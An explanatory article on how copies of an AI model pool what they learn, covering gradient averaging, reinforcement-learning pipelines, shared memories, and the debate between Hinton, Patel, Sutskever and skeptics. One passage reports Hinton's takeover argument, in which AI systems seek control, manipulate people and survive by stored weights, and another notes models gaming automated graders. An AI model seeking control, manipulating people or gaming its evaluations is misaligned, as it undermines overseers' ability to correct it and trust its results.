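# Knowledge pooling among copies of an AI model, and proposals to limit how many run in parallel

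## How copies of one model can share what they learn

Knowledge pooling is any process that makes what one copy of an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns available to the other copies. A company that has trained a large model can run many copies at once, each on a different conversation or task. Because the copies start out identical, whatever one learns can in principle pass to all the others. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, argues that it gives digital minds a decisive advantage over biological ones, while skeptics think less can be pooled than the term suggests. Some proposals would set a legal limit on how many copies may run in parallel, or forbid developers from training on what the copies do in use.

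### Models, weights and copies

A model is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs, such as a question into an answer. The leading models are neural networks, which the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes as mathematical structures of interconnected nodes, inspired by the human brain. Each connection has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one node affects the next. Large models have hundreds of billions of weights. The weights hold what the model has learned and are stored as a file. Anyone with the file can run as many copies of the model as their chips allow.

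A copy, or instance, is one running process of a model. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) distinguishes the physical instance, a piece of hardware running the model, from the virtual instance, the model as it takes part in a single conversation. One chip can serve many conversations in parallel, and successive turns of one conversation may run on servers in different states. The number of copies therefore depends on whether one counts machines or conversations, which matters for any rule that would limit that number. The distinction matters less for pooling, since all the copies start from the same weights either way.

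Training sets a model's weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the first and largest stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Inference is running the trained model to get an answer.

A model is trained in small steps. At each step, the computer runs the model on some data, measures how wrong the outputs are (the loss) and calculates a gradient, a list of numbers showing how quickly the loss would rise as each weight increased. It then subtracts a small multiple of each number from the corresponding weight, which changes the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. This change is called a weight update. During inference, a running copy can use what it read earlier in a conversation because that text is still part of its input, but its weights do not change.

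### Averaging gradients

The most direct way to pool learning is for each copy to calculate a gradient on its own data and for all copies to apply the average. A model with a single weight w, which predicts y as wx, is enough to show why this works. The weight starts at 0, and the loss on an example (x, y) is ½(wx − y)², so the gradient is (wx − y)x.

Copy A gets the example (1, 2). It outputs 0 where the right answer is 2, and its gradient is (0 − 2) × 1 = −2. Copy B gets (2, 2), and its gradient is (0 − 2) × 2 = −4. The mean of the two gradients is −3.

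If a single learner gets both examples, its loss is the average of the two losses. The gradient of that average is ½(5w − 6), which is −3 at w = 0, the same value the copies got by averaging their gradients.

The copies and the single learner also match after the next step. If each update subtracts a tenth of the gradient, both copies and the single learner move to w = 0.3. The copies' gradients are then −1.7 and −2.8, and their mean, −2.25, equals the single learner's gradient. With more steps, all three approach w = 1.2, the value that best fits the two examples together. Copy A never received copy B's example, yet it approaches the same weight as a learner with both examples.

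This works for a model of any size and any number of copies, because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. The copies must hold the same weights when they calculate their gradients, and if they handle unequal shares of the data, the average must be weighted by the size of each share. *Multi-Dataset Inverse Problem Solving with Distributed Generative AI* (2026) gives the general formula for a batch of data divided into any number of equal parts. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) includes a numerical check with four copies of a toy model, in which the averaged gradient matched the gradient on the whole batch to within 0.000000015, a gap due to rounding.

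Developers already train large models this way, using a technique called data parallelism. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small language model trained on eight chips, each holding a full copy. Between updates, each chip processes 65,536 tokens (words or pieces of words). The chips then average their gradients and apply the same update, so the copies stay identical and each learns from all 524,288 tokens. When a model is too big for one chip, developers split each copy across several chips and use data parallelism between the copies.

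The copies exchange a gradient as large as the model itself once per update, while the training examples stay where they are. In the eight-chip example, the gradient is about 256 megabytes. By the same formula, at two bytes per weight, a model with a trillion weights would need two terabytes. The copies have to be identical because a gradient is a list of adjustments to particular weights and is useless in a network whose weights are arranged differently.

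Rounding complicates the equality somewhat. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit, and these differences can grow over a long training run. Xin (2026), in *MoE Pretraining*, trained small language models on the same data from the same starting weights, changing only how the work was split among processes. Some were mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many sub-networks. Their final predictions differed from those of a single-process run about 80 percent as much as they would have if training had started from different random weights. For a conventional model, the figure was 12 percent at high numerical precision and 58 percent at lower precision. The quality of the mixture-of-experts models still stayed within the ordinary variation between runs. Splitting the work can therefore produce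 a different model from the one a single learner would have become without making it worse, at least at the small scale Xin tested.

Copies can also train separately for a while and then average their weights or their weight changes. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) describes a version where each worker takes a fixed number of steps before the workers combine their accumulated changes. This greatly reduces communication, but it gives up the guarantee, because the copies' weights differ after even one separate step. Researchers disagree about how much is lost when copies train separately for a long time.

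The success of data parallelism is good evidence that the arithmetic of combining copies' updates works at scale. It is weaker evidence that deployed copies can share what they learn, because in ordinary training the developer collects the data beforehand and divides it among the copies, so no copy encounters information the developer did not already have.

### Gathering experience for one learner

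Copies produce new material in reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model attempts tasks and the behavior that scores well is strengthened. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a loop in which copies of the model generate attempts, an assessor scores them, and a training step uses the scores to update the weights. The assessor may be another model or a simple program, such as one that checks whether code passes its tests.

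In large systems, the running copies and the learner are often on separate machines. The copies send samples, meaning their attempts and the scores for them, to the learner, which sends new weights back (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *SparseRL-Sync*). The samples are usually much smaller than the weights.

The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), on a pair of coding models, describes this kind of sharing at a large scale. Copies of the model worked on programming, command-line and mathematics tasks in isolated software environments, with several thousand running at once. Rewards for the programming tasks were based on the project's own tests. The learner sent new weights to every copy after every second update. A trick that worked in one environment could therefore soon influence how every copy behaved, without any copy having to describe it to another.

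Such frequent updates are practical within a data center, even though the weights are large. Hu and colleagues list reported times for sending out a model of roughly a terabyte, and the faster systems need between about 1 and 20 seconds. Their own method, at the low end of that range, sends only the numbers that change after rounding. Almost every weight changes at each update in the learner's high-precision version, but most of the changes are so small that they vanish when the learner rounds the weights to the 16-bit format that the running copies use. Only around 1 percent of the rounded numbers differ from one version to the next, and each copy can reconstruct the new weights exactly from those. Savings of this kind matter much more between distant sites with slower connections.

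Copies don't need to be as uniform when they gather experience as when they average gradients. The learner can use attempts from copies that are a few versions behind. The developers of the Laguna models accepted attempts up to ten updates old. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a system in which running copies adopt new weights at different times, so the whole group never has to stop and wait. But *Train High, Ship Low* (2026) points out that many training methods work poorly unless the samples come from the current version of the model.

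Other methods can use records from a different model. In distillation, developers train one model to imitate the outputs of another, usually a larger and more capable one. The two need not share a design, so a model can learn from another's experience even when it can't use the other's weights.

### Fixed weights after release, and shared text

Averaging gradients and gathering experience for a learner both happen during training. Once a model is in use, its weights usually stay fixed until the developer releases a new version. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* notes that telling a chatbot it did well has no effect on its weights. When a chatbot seems to remember a user, it is drawing on stored text from earlier chats. Developers do collect feedback from use and train later versions on it, which is a kind of pooling, but the copies already running don't benefit until they get the new weights.

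Exceptions include a few products that developers retrain frequently on data from their use. So far, models have altered their own weights only in small experiments. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes one from November 2026, in which a model with 27 billion weights edited some of them and raised its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 57.2 to 63.8 percent. Three smaller versions either made no edit or made edits that broke them.

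The reasons for keeping weights fixed are mostly practical. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) lists the cost of training equipment, the need to repeat safety checks after every update, and the risk of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier abilities when it learns something new.

Unless someone changes the weights, running copies of a model can share what they learn only as text. The text may be a message from one copy to another, a file of notes, or a searchable memory that many copies read and write. Tablan and colleagues, who work for a company that makes such a memory, tested one on 97 simulated customer-service tasks at a bank. After each task the model wrote a short rule for what to do in a given situation, and it could search these rules during later attempts. Copies need to share only a few sentences, and can do so as soon as a task ends.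 But the text must also reach the copy that needs it, and in this system a rule had no effect unless a copy ran a search that found it.

Different models can also share what they learn. Mistral Large, a model with downloadable weights, had a success rate 22 percentage points higher when it used rules written by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 than when it had no memory. Claude gained about 7 points from Mistral's rules. These figures probably overstate the benefit, because the rules came from earlier attempts at the same tasks, and the model writing them had seen the correct solution after each failure. The results show that one model can use another's notes, but they don't show that the notes help with unfamiliar problems. Tablan and colleagues also cite earlier work in which borrowed memories left a model worse off than no memory at all, because the notes reflected habits specific to the model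 that wrote them.

Disagreement about pooling is mainly about four questions. Can copies that have learned separately for a long time combine what they learned without loss? How much can deployed copies teach one another? Is pooling really much better than the ways human groups learn? What would a cap on computing power, or on the number of copies, actually restrain?

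## The view that pooling gives digital minds a decisive advantage

Geoffrey Hinton thinks that copies of a digital mind can share what they learn far better than people can, and that this is a major reason to expect AI to become much more intelligent than us. Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, had long assumed that making them more like brains would make them smarter. By May 2023, when he announced that he was leaving Google, he had concluded that digital computers already had something better than a brain.

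### Mortal computation

Hinton arrived at the argument while trying to design more brainlike machines. A basic rule of computing is that software is separate from hardware, so the same program gives the same results on any suitable machine. In a 2022 paper on a learning method called the forward-forward algorithm, Hinton also proposed a kind of computer that would break this rule. He called the approach mortal computation. The learned knowledge and the hardware would be inseparable, as he explains in *We will see a completely new type of computer*.

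Analog hardware was attractive because it could use less energy. A digital chip runs its transistors at high power so that each is reliably on or off, and multiplying two 16-bit numbers takes about 256 operations on single bits. An analog circuit can do the multiplication in one physical step. If the voltage across a component represents the input, and the component's conductance (how easily current flows through it) represents the weight, the current equals their product. In a 2023 *New Yorker* profile that Scanlan annotated, Joshua Rothman quotes Hinton's estimate that such hardware could cut power use from a megawatt to thirty watts.

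The drawback of analog hardware is that nobody could copy a network's knowledge exactly. Analog components vary slightly, and a network that learns on them comes to rely on the quirks of its hardware. Its weights would be of little use in another machine, and its knowledge would be lost when the hardware failed. The same is true of brains, because each has its own neurons and wiring. A digital model, by contrast, works the same way on any chips that run it.

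The line between digital and analog computation may be less sharp than Hinton suggests. In *Hinton*, a forum post about the proposal, the gears to ascension (2023) argued that engineers could scan an analog chip, build an inexact copy and then train the copy to imitate the original. That would still be much harder than copying a file, and no one can do it with a human brain, so the contrast between digital models and people still holds.

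### Teaching by imitation

A mortal machine could pass on some of its knowledge through distillation, a technique Hinton helped develop, in which a younger machine learns to imitate the older one's outputs. The student network learns from all the probabilities the teacher network assigns, including those for wrong answers. In Rothman's profile, Hinton compares this to an art teacher describing a painting as an odd Titian with something of Raphael in it, which teaches the class more than Titian's name alone.

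In a January 2026 lecture at Queen's University in Canada, summarized in Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026), Hinton also gave the example of a BMW, which is much more like a garbage truck than a carrot. A good network shown a BMW gives "garbage truck" a higher probability than "carrot", even though both are very unlikely, and a student network that matches these probabilities learns the resemblance. A language model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens produces 32,000 probabilities each time it predicts the next token. Naming only the correct token conveys at most about 15 bits, where a bit is the information in the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question.

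People can't hand over the probabilities in their heads, so a human teacher produces sentences, and the students adjust the connections in their own brains until they could have said something similar. Hinton estimates that a sentence contains about 100 bits of information. *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, an abstract for one of his lectures, calls education "a slow and painful process". At a conference in May 2023, he used quantum mechanics as an example, and Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* quotes him on how long it takes someone who has learned a lot of it to get another person to understand it.

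### Ten thousand copies

Digital copies can study different data and average the changes to their weights, so they don't need to imitate one another. Hinton made this point in a Cambridge lecture in May 2023, according to the abstract in the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023). Earlier that month he had told the BBC that it was as if 10,000 people all automatically knew whatever any one of them learned, as Taylor's *'The Godfather of A.I.' warns of 'nightmare scenario'* (2023) reports.

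The argument has hardly changed since. In a 2026 podcast interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton describes the same procedure and calls it "very democratic". At Queen's he asked his audience to imagine a thousand students who each take a different one of the university's thousand courses. If they could share weights as they studied, after a few years every student would know the content of every course.

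This is data parallelism, an established way to train models. But the students in Hinton's example share what they learn throughout their studies. It is less clear whether copies that trained separately and combined their weights only at the end would do as well.

### Why the argument changed his view of the danger

Hinton spent his last few years at Google working on brainlike hardware because he believed that making machines more like the brain would make them smarter. He told Kantrowitz that he then "suddenly realized" digital systems could share knowledge much better than brains can (quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI architecture*).

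Hinton supports this by comparing the size of chatbots and the human brain. In an interview with Scott Pelley, excerpted by Digital Scholarship, he said that the biggest chatbots had about a trillion connections and a human brain about 100 trillion, yet the chatbots knew far more. He took this to suggest that chatbots have a much better way of getting knowledge into their connections. One possible reason, according to his lecture abstracts, is that copies can average their changes. Another is backpropagation, the standard method for calculating gradients, which he thinks works better in large networks than any learning method yet found for analog hardware.

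A simpler explanation for much of the difference is that the models are trained on more text than a person could read. A person who read 250 words a minute for 16 hours a day would get through about 7 billion words in 80 years, whereas developers train large models on trillions. If a chatbot has thousands of times more knowledge than any one person, as Hinton says, the amount of text alone would roughly account for it. The brain's larger number of connections also does not show that it learns badly, because it has little time to acquire knowledge relative to its room for storing it. Eighty years is about 2.5 billion seconds, so a brain has some 40,000 connections for every second of experience.

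Even so, pooling makes it practical to read so much. A single learner with the same text and unlimited time could reach the same weights, but if 10,000 machines need ten weeks, one machine would need about 1,900 years. People can also divide up the reading, but they can't merge what they have learned into one brain.

To reach his conclusion about danger, Hinton also argues that useful AI systems will need to set their own subgoals, that gaining more control helps with almost any goal, and that systems much smarter than people will be good at manipulating them. Exact copying makes such a system harder to get rid of, since it can survive the destruction of its hardware as long as its weights are stored somewhere. "My guess is that they will take over," he told an audience in Toronto, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during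 academic talk*. *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction within 30 years at 10 to 20 percent.

Pooling supports only the part of this argument about ability. Someone could accept everything Hinton says about shared learning and still agree with Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with him. LeCun told Rothman that the desire to dominate has nothing to do with intelligence and that it will be relatively easy to give AI systems goals that match ours.

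### A trillion bits against a hundred

Hinton often expresses the advantage as a difference in bandwidth, though his figures vary. According to the abstract in the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, from June 2025, digital copies share information millions of times more efficiently than people. In another lecture, summarized in Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton*, he compared a billion bits per exchange with 100 bits per sentence, a ratio of ten million. At Queen's he put the advantage at billions of times. He told Kantrowitz that copies with a trillion connections would exchange on the order of a trillion bits, as much as 10 billion sentences. That figure allows only one bit per weight, and at the more usual two bytes the total would be 16 trillion bits.

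Coupé and colleagues compared 17 languages in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* (2019) and found that speakers convey about 39 bits a second on average, whether the language is spoken quickly or slowly. At that rate, a trillion bits would take about 800 years of nonstop talking, while computers in a data center can exchange that much in seconds.

But the size of a message is a poor measure of how much its receiver learns. Suppose that one copy of a model with a trillion weights trains on a million tokens of new text. Nearly every weight changes a little, so the update is at least a trillion bits long. Yet the computer calculated that update from the starting weights and the text, and every other copy already has the starting weights. If W is the starting weights, D the new text and U the update, then

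H(U | W) ≤ H(D | W)

Here H(U | W) is the average number of bits needed to specify U for someone who already knows W, and H(D | W) is the same quantity for the text, D. The inequality holds because anyone with W and D can run the same training and get U. (Training also involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, but those carry no information about the world.) The update therefore can't contain more evidence than the text did.

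A million tokens of English is about 750,000 words, or around four megabytes of plain text. It contains less information than that, since a trained model can already predict much of what it reads. A trillion bits is 125 gigabytes, about 30,000 times the size of the text. A person could read the text aloud in a little over 80 hours, so conveying this amount of learning by speech would take about two working weeks rather than the 800 years.

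The comparison becomes more favorable to Hinton's argument as the number of copies grows, because the total amount of text increases while the averaged update stays the same size. If 10,000 copies each read a different million tokens, the text totals 40 gigabytes, a third of the size of a trillion-bit update. The text becomes larger than the update at around 31,000 copies, or at 500,000 if each weight takes two bytes. So at the scale Hinton usually describes, sending the text would take less bandwidth than sending the update.

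A defender of Hinton can reply that the real gain is that copies don't have to relearn what others have learned. A copy that receives text must still train on it, whereas a copy that receives an update only has to add it to its weights. Suppose each of the 10,000 copies needs an hour to learn from its own text. If they exchange text, each will need another 9,999 hours, or more than a year, to learn from everyone else's. They can finish soon after the first hour if they exchange updates instead.

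I think this is also the better reading of Hinton's quantum mechanics example.

A textbook is only a megabyte or two of text, so a student can download it in a second. Learning it takes months because the student has to work through the ideas, so a faster channel between teacher and student would barely help.

A copy can gain far more from another copy's finished learning than from the evidence behind it. In Lichtenberg's report, Hinton gives the example of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, which first imitated expert moves and became far stronger than the experts once it generated its own training data. The rules of Go fit on a page, and a second copy that had only those rules could in principle rediscover all of that skill, but it would have to play an enormous number of games. With the first copy's weights, it would have the skill immediately.

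This benefit comes from copying weights, and averaging is only one way to get it. A developer could instead gather all the text, train one learner on it and send the new weights to every copy. Hinton's case therefore rests mostly on its first step, that digital knowledge can be copied exactly. The trillion bits are better understood as the amount of data sent during sharing than as how much the copies gain from it.

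### What the argument assumes about learning in use

Hinton's examples of pooling are chatbots such as GPT-4, Gemini and GPT-5, which acquired most of their knowledge in training. He told the Queen's audience that sharing among copies is why GPT-5 can answer questions about tax filing dates in Slovenia. That explains how a model comes to know so much before its release, but it doesn't follow that copies quickly share what they learn from users afterward.

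For copies to pool what they learn as they run, their weights would have to change in use, or the developer would have to retrain the model very often, and neither is usual today. Rothman's profile notes that brains, by contrast, learn continuously.

The copies would also need a way to tell which lessons were right. When a model trains on existing text, the next word in the text is the correct answer. A copy that gives a customer advice may never get feedback on whether the advice worked. Averaging would spread mistaken lessons as efficiently as correct ones.

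Hinton has suggested one way a model could correct itself without outside feedback. If it reasons from some of its beliefs to a conclusion that contradicts another, it can learn from the inconsistency. Lichtenberg reports him telling an audience that language models could become "hugely smarter" this way without much more data. Copies could divide up that work and share the results, but they could do so in a data center without interacting with users. If Hinton is right, the most valuable pooling may not depend on deployment.

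## The view that learning on the job could make copies jointly superhuman

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, expects the most important pooling to happen after a model's release. In a June essay on how soon AI will match human workers, Patel (2025) imagines a model that can learn on the job as people do. Copies would work throughout the economy, each learning a different job, and would combine what they learned, so one model would in effect be learning every job in the world. Patel thinks it could soon become a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, without further advances in algorithms.

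Patel calls this a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion". An intelligence explosion usually means that AI systems design better AI systems, which in turn design even better ones. In his version, the systems improve through experience at work.

### One learner in every job

Patel spent more than 100 hours building AI tools for his podcast and found that they didn't get better with practice. When he wrote an essay with a model passage by passage, its suggestions became useful after about four paragraphs, once it had seen how he rewrote the earlier ones. The model lost what it had learned when the session ended. Patel doubts that saving notes would solve the problem. He compares it to teaching the saxophone by letting each student try once and then giving written instructions to the next student, who would still play badly. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job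 as easily as a person does.

Such a learner could be so powerful because its copies gain experience in parallel. Suppose an economy has 1,000 occupations and a company places 100 copies in each. After one year, the copies together have 100 years of experience in every occupation, or two and a half 40-year careers. No person could get that much experience in even one occupation.

This argument makes a stronger case for breadth than for depth. A model that did every job as well as a competent worker would know more than anyone alive, but the best surgeon might still be better at surgery. To overtake the surgeon, the model would have to keep learning from its extra years of practice, or use what it knew from other fields. Some lessons also take time however many copies are at work. If the faults in a bridge design take ten years to appear, a hundred copies designing bridges would still have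 to wait ten years to learn from them.

Learning this well might also take a lot of computation. In a reply to the essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated that a human brain does roughly 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime. He expected training runs to reach 10²⁷ soon, enough for more than 3,000 lifetimes. If a model could learn as much from each experience as a person does, with the same amount of computation, developers would already have enough chips to make it vastly superhuman. Greenblatt concluded that models will probably need either more experience than people or more computation for each lesson. In that case, the supply of chips could limit the explosion even if there were plenty of jobs to learn from.

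In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel described a way the pooling might work, which the AI researcher Beren Millidge had suggested to him. Copies would do jobs and bring what they learned back to a "hive mind" model, which would absorb it in batches through distillation. This is closer to gathering experience for one learner than to the constant averaging that Hinton describes. The copies could also specialize, since distillation doesn't require them to have identical weights.

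In the same essay, Patel explains why he thinks developers can't teach all the skills in advance. At a dinner, a biologist told him that her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the table replied that it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel answers that another laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that workers meet too many such small tasks every day for anyone to build a separate training program for each.

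The example supports the case for learning on the job but raises a problem for pooling, because what a copy learns about one laboratory's slides may be useless in the next. If most of the skill in a job is specific to one workplace, copies need to learn at work but have less to teach one another.

### Firms staffed by copies

In an earlier essay, *What fully automated firms will look like* (January 2025), Patel imagines Google run by copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The real Pichai sees mostly summaries and filtered reports, but copies of the AI could review every code change and answer every customer. A central "mega-Sundar" would absorb what they learned. The copies might send it text or their internal representations, or specific insights might be written into its weights.

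Copying would also let a company reproduce a whole team. If a small group built an unusually good rocket, a thousand copies of the group could each try a different engineering problem. Human companies can't do this. Patel, following the writer Gwern Branwen, thinks this is one reason successful firms don't take over the economy.

But Patel doesn't think one giant firm is inevitable. A company that plans everything internally can drift away from what customers want, and profits and losses correct that drift. He also says he is only 25 percent sure that the essay roughly describes how such firms would work. In an earlier interview, *Human evolution and AI evolution* (Greenberg, 2024), he said that learning to run an efficient firm of AIs would probably take many years, since people have needed thousands of years to learn to manage large organizations. Even with perfect communication among workers,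 a company would still have to work out how to divide the work and which of its plans to drop.

### Sutskever's eager student

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, also expects a powerful AI to do much of its learning after release. In a November 2025 interview, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he told Patel that the idea of a finished machine that can do everything had misled people. He said that humans lack most knowledge and rely on continual learning. He imagined releasing something like "a superintelligent 15-year-old", an excellent student who knows little and goes off to become a programmer or a doctor. He thought a system able to learn as well as a human was 5 to 20 years away.

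Sutskever and Patel agreed up to this point. Patel then asked whether copies that learned different jobs and merged their knowledge would bring about an intelligence explosion. Sutskever answered that very rapid economic growth was possible, but that its speed was hard to predict because the world is big and different parts move at different speeds.

They disagreed more clearly about whether one company's model would learn every job. Sutskever expects companies to specialize. One might use a great deal of computing power and experience to become superb at litigation, and its rivals would choose other fields rather than repeat all that learning. Patel objected that the first company to have such a learner could put a copy in every job. Sutskever called this a valid argument but said he had a "strong intuition" that events would not go that way.

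Patel's argument is stronger, at least in theory. The resources needed to catch up explain why a rival might stay out of litigation, but not why the leader would stay out of medicine, since its copies can study both fields at once. Specialization would need some other cause, such as a shortage of chips or hospitals that refuse to share their data.

Sutskever also expected diminishing returns from having many identical researchers, such as copies of himself, because research benefits from people who think differently. Copies of a model that spent years in different jobs would presumably come to think differently too. Merging them into one model could remove some of the variety that made them worth consulting separately.

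### Why practice might be indispensable

Patel's argument works only if models can learn things on the job that they couldn't learn in a data center. Reed (2026) sets out the case that they can in *The Goodhart Singularity*. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when people target it.

Reed observes that models become good at what they have a chance to practice. They could learn programming from the internet because it is full of code, which is the finished work itself. For most other jobs, the internet has only descriptions and advice. Training on those is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games. A more efficient learning algorithm wouldn't solve this problem, because it gets more out of each example but still needs examples to learn from.

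Developers could try to simulate the missing practice, but they would need a way to tell whether the model had done well. Reed points to SWE-bench, a test built from real programming problems, where human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automated graders accept. A model trained against such a grader might raise its score without becoming much more useful. Success in many jobs also depends on what customers, voters or opponents will do, a point Reed takes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. People reveal their preferences by acting on them, so a simulator has no record of those preferences beforehand.

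Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed hold a similar view. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, their "big world hypothesis" is that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent must keep correcting its picture of the world. They founded a company to build agents that learn this way.

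Models can go far in mathematics without practice in the wider world. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, found with the help of the company's model Claude. This is compatible with Reed's argument, because computers can check proofs, so a model can practice mathematics in a data center. But it means the exceptions to his rule include some of the hardest intellectual work people have attempted. Raj (2026) reports in *Superintelligence is arriving* that Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, responded that models no longer lacked intelligence but still lacked "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". That is close to Reed's list of what is missing, although Wang seems to expect models to acquire it much sooner.

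Even if practice is necessary, it may not require many copies. A young doctor becomes competent after a few years and a few thousand patients. A model that learned as efficiently could get the same practice from a handful of copies in a few cooperating hospitals. Reed accepts that developers could also recreate parts of the economy themselves, such as by building factories, but he expects this to be slow and expensive. His argument is therefore good evidence that AI needs contact with the world, but weaker evidence that it needs mass deployment. The number of copies matters most if models still need far more experience than people do.

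### The rival route through automated research

Many people in the industry expect the decisive progress to come from inside the laboratories. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, for example, wrote in *Import AI 455* (2026) that there is at least a 60 percent chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor with no human involvement by the end of 2028. On this view, the copies that matter are those doing AI research, and a company could run them all in its own data centers.

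Developers have already delegated part of their AI research to models. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude was leading 26 percent of its model research and development, according to CityNews' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). The company used "leading" to mean that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision. The same month, OpenAI announced an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks.

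Patel doubted in December 2025 that such researchers would get far, because he found it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would discover the algorithm for human-like learning, which people have sought for most of a century. One reader replied that automated researchers need only speed up the usual process, and might deliver continual learning in 1 to 3 years if it is 5 to 15 years away at the ordinary pace. Anthropic's figure suggests that models can do a lot of research without learning on the job, though doing supervised tasks is easier than inventing a new kind of learning.

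Reed has a different objection, which is that automated researchers would need a wide range of real problems to compare learning algorithms. This suggests that laboratories can't cut themselves off from the world entirely. It doesn't show that they need copies in every occupation, because a modest sample of jobs might be enough for choosing an algorithm.

The two routes could also work together, with automated research producing the learner, which would then learn the jobs. A co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, made this case in a reply to Patel's June essay. He gave even odds that models would learn flexibly on the job by the end of 2028, four years before Patel's date, because he expected AI to be speeding up research by then.

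Pooling could make up for poor learning by individual copies. The reader who replied to the December essay imagined a large group of AIs that notices a missing skill, collects examples of it, builds practice tasks and retrains the model. Suppose the model needs 1,000 times as much experience as a person to learn a skill that takes a person a year. Ten thousand copies would gather that much in about five weeks. The method works only for things that many copies can attempt at once, and the reader pointed out that nobody can send 1,000 copies into 1,000 different wars.

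### Would the provider with the most copies pull ahead?

If models learn mainly from use, a company with more copies at work should improve its model faster, and a better model should attract more customers. Patel draws this conclusion in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026). He expects a developer's main model to change every day, which he also takes as a reason not to settle on safety regulation yet. He predicts that companies will release their best models sooner, since holding one back means losing experience to competitors. Anthropic used its Mythos model internally for about four months before its public release in June 2026. Patel also expects companies to offer discounts to customers who let the model train on their work, and perhaps to deny the best models to those who refuse.

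Yet Patel had given reasons in December 2025 to doubt that anyone would dominate the market. He expected continual learning to arrive in stages, with competitors copying each step. He also expected later copies in the same job to learn less that was new. The first 1,000 AI consultants might each learn a great deal, but the millionth would probably see little that the others had missed. He suggested that the gains might follow a power law in the number of copies, with each tenfold increase cutting the remaining errors by the same proportion.

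The feedback is much weaker under a power law. Suppose that running ten times as many copies halves a model's errors. A company with twice as many copies as an otherwise equal competitor then makes about 19 percent fewer errors. If both double their copies, the advantage is still 19 percent, so growth alone doesn't widen the gap.

More generally, let r be the ratio of the leader's copies to its rival's, and let errors shrink in proportion to n^(−b) as the number of copies, n, grows. The rival then makes r^b times as many errors as the leader. If customers respond by dividing themselves in the ratio (r^b)^k, where k measures how strongly they care about errors, the leader's advantage in copies goes from r to

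r^(bk)

This is larger than r only if bk is greater than 1. In the example b is about 0.3, so k would have to be above 3.3, which means that a leader making 19 percent fewer errors than its rival would have to attract more than twice as many customers. That could happen where small differences in quality decide the outcome, as they may in litigation or trading. It is less likely where customers also care about price, or where the cheaper model is good enough.

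Patel also expects customers to become reluctant to switch models, because they would lose one that had spent months learning how their organization works. This would help companies charge more, but it wouldn't necessarily help the leader grow, because the second-best company's customers would be just as reluctant to leave.

So far, competition has stayed close. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 45.5 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, and Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 46.8, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*. New models from SpaceXAI and Meta appeared to be only months behind. Patel also notes that earlier predictions of a runaway advantage from user data did not come true. But those companies' models had weights that stayed fixed in use, so their record is weak evidence about what would happen if a model improved with every day of work.

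The feedback also depends on lessons from customers reaching the main model, which may not happen. Patel acknowledges that merging many customers' separately updated weights could be harder than updating one customer's. Large organizations may also have little reason to want their updates merged. A chip runs efficiently only when it handles many requests with the same weights, more than 2,400 at once by Patel's estimate for one leading design. A big company could generate enough requests to justify a private version of the model, while a version for an individual user might be a hundred times less efficient. A law firm with its own version could keep what the model learned from its cases away from competitors. The provider would have a loyal customer, but the provider's other copies would learn nothing from the firm's work.

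## The view that pooling is narrower than it sounds

Skeptics mostly accept that copies of a model can share what they learn, but they doubt that deployed copies share as much, or as quickly, as Hinton and Patel suggest. Some of their objections are about how companies run models today, and better engineering might resolve these. Others would apply to any system that learned from many people at once.

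### No learning in real time

In March 2026, a column in the South Korean outlet OhmyNews argued that Hinton gives the public a misleading picture of AI. According to the column, his comparison with 10,000 people who all know whatever one of them learns makes it sound as if chatbots in different data centers learn from their users and immediately update one another. The column objects that a chatbot's weights don't change while people use it, and that people mistake its stored records of their chats for learning. The columnist admits that this reading may be too harsh and that Hinton's words would be harmless among experts, but thinks most listeners would take them literally.

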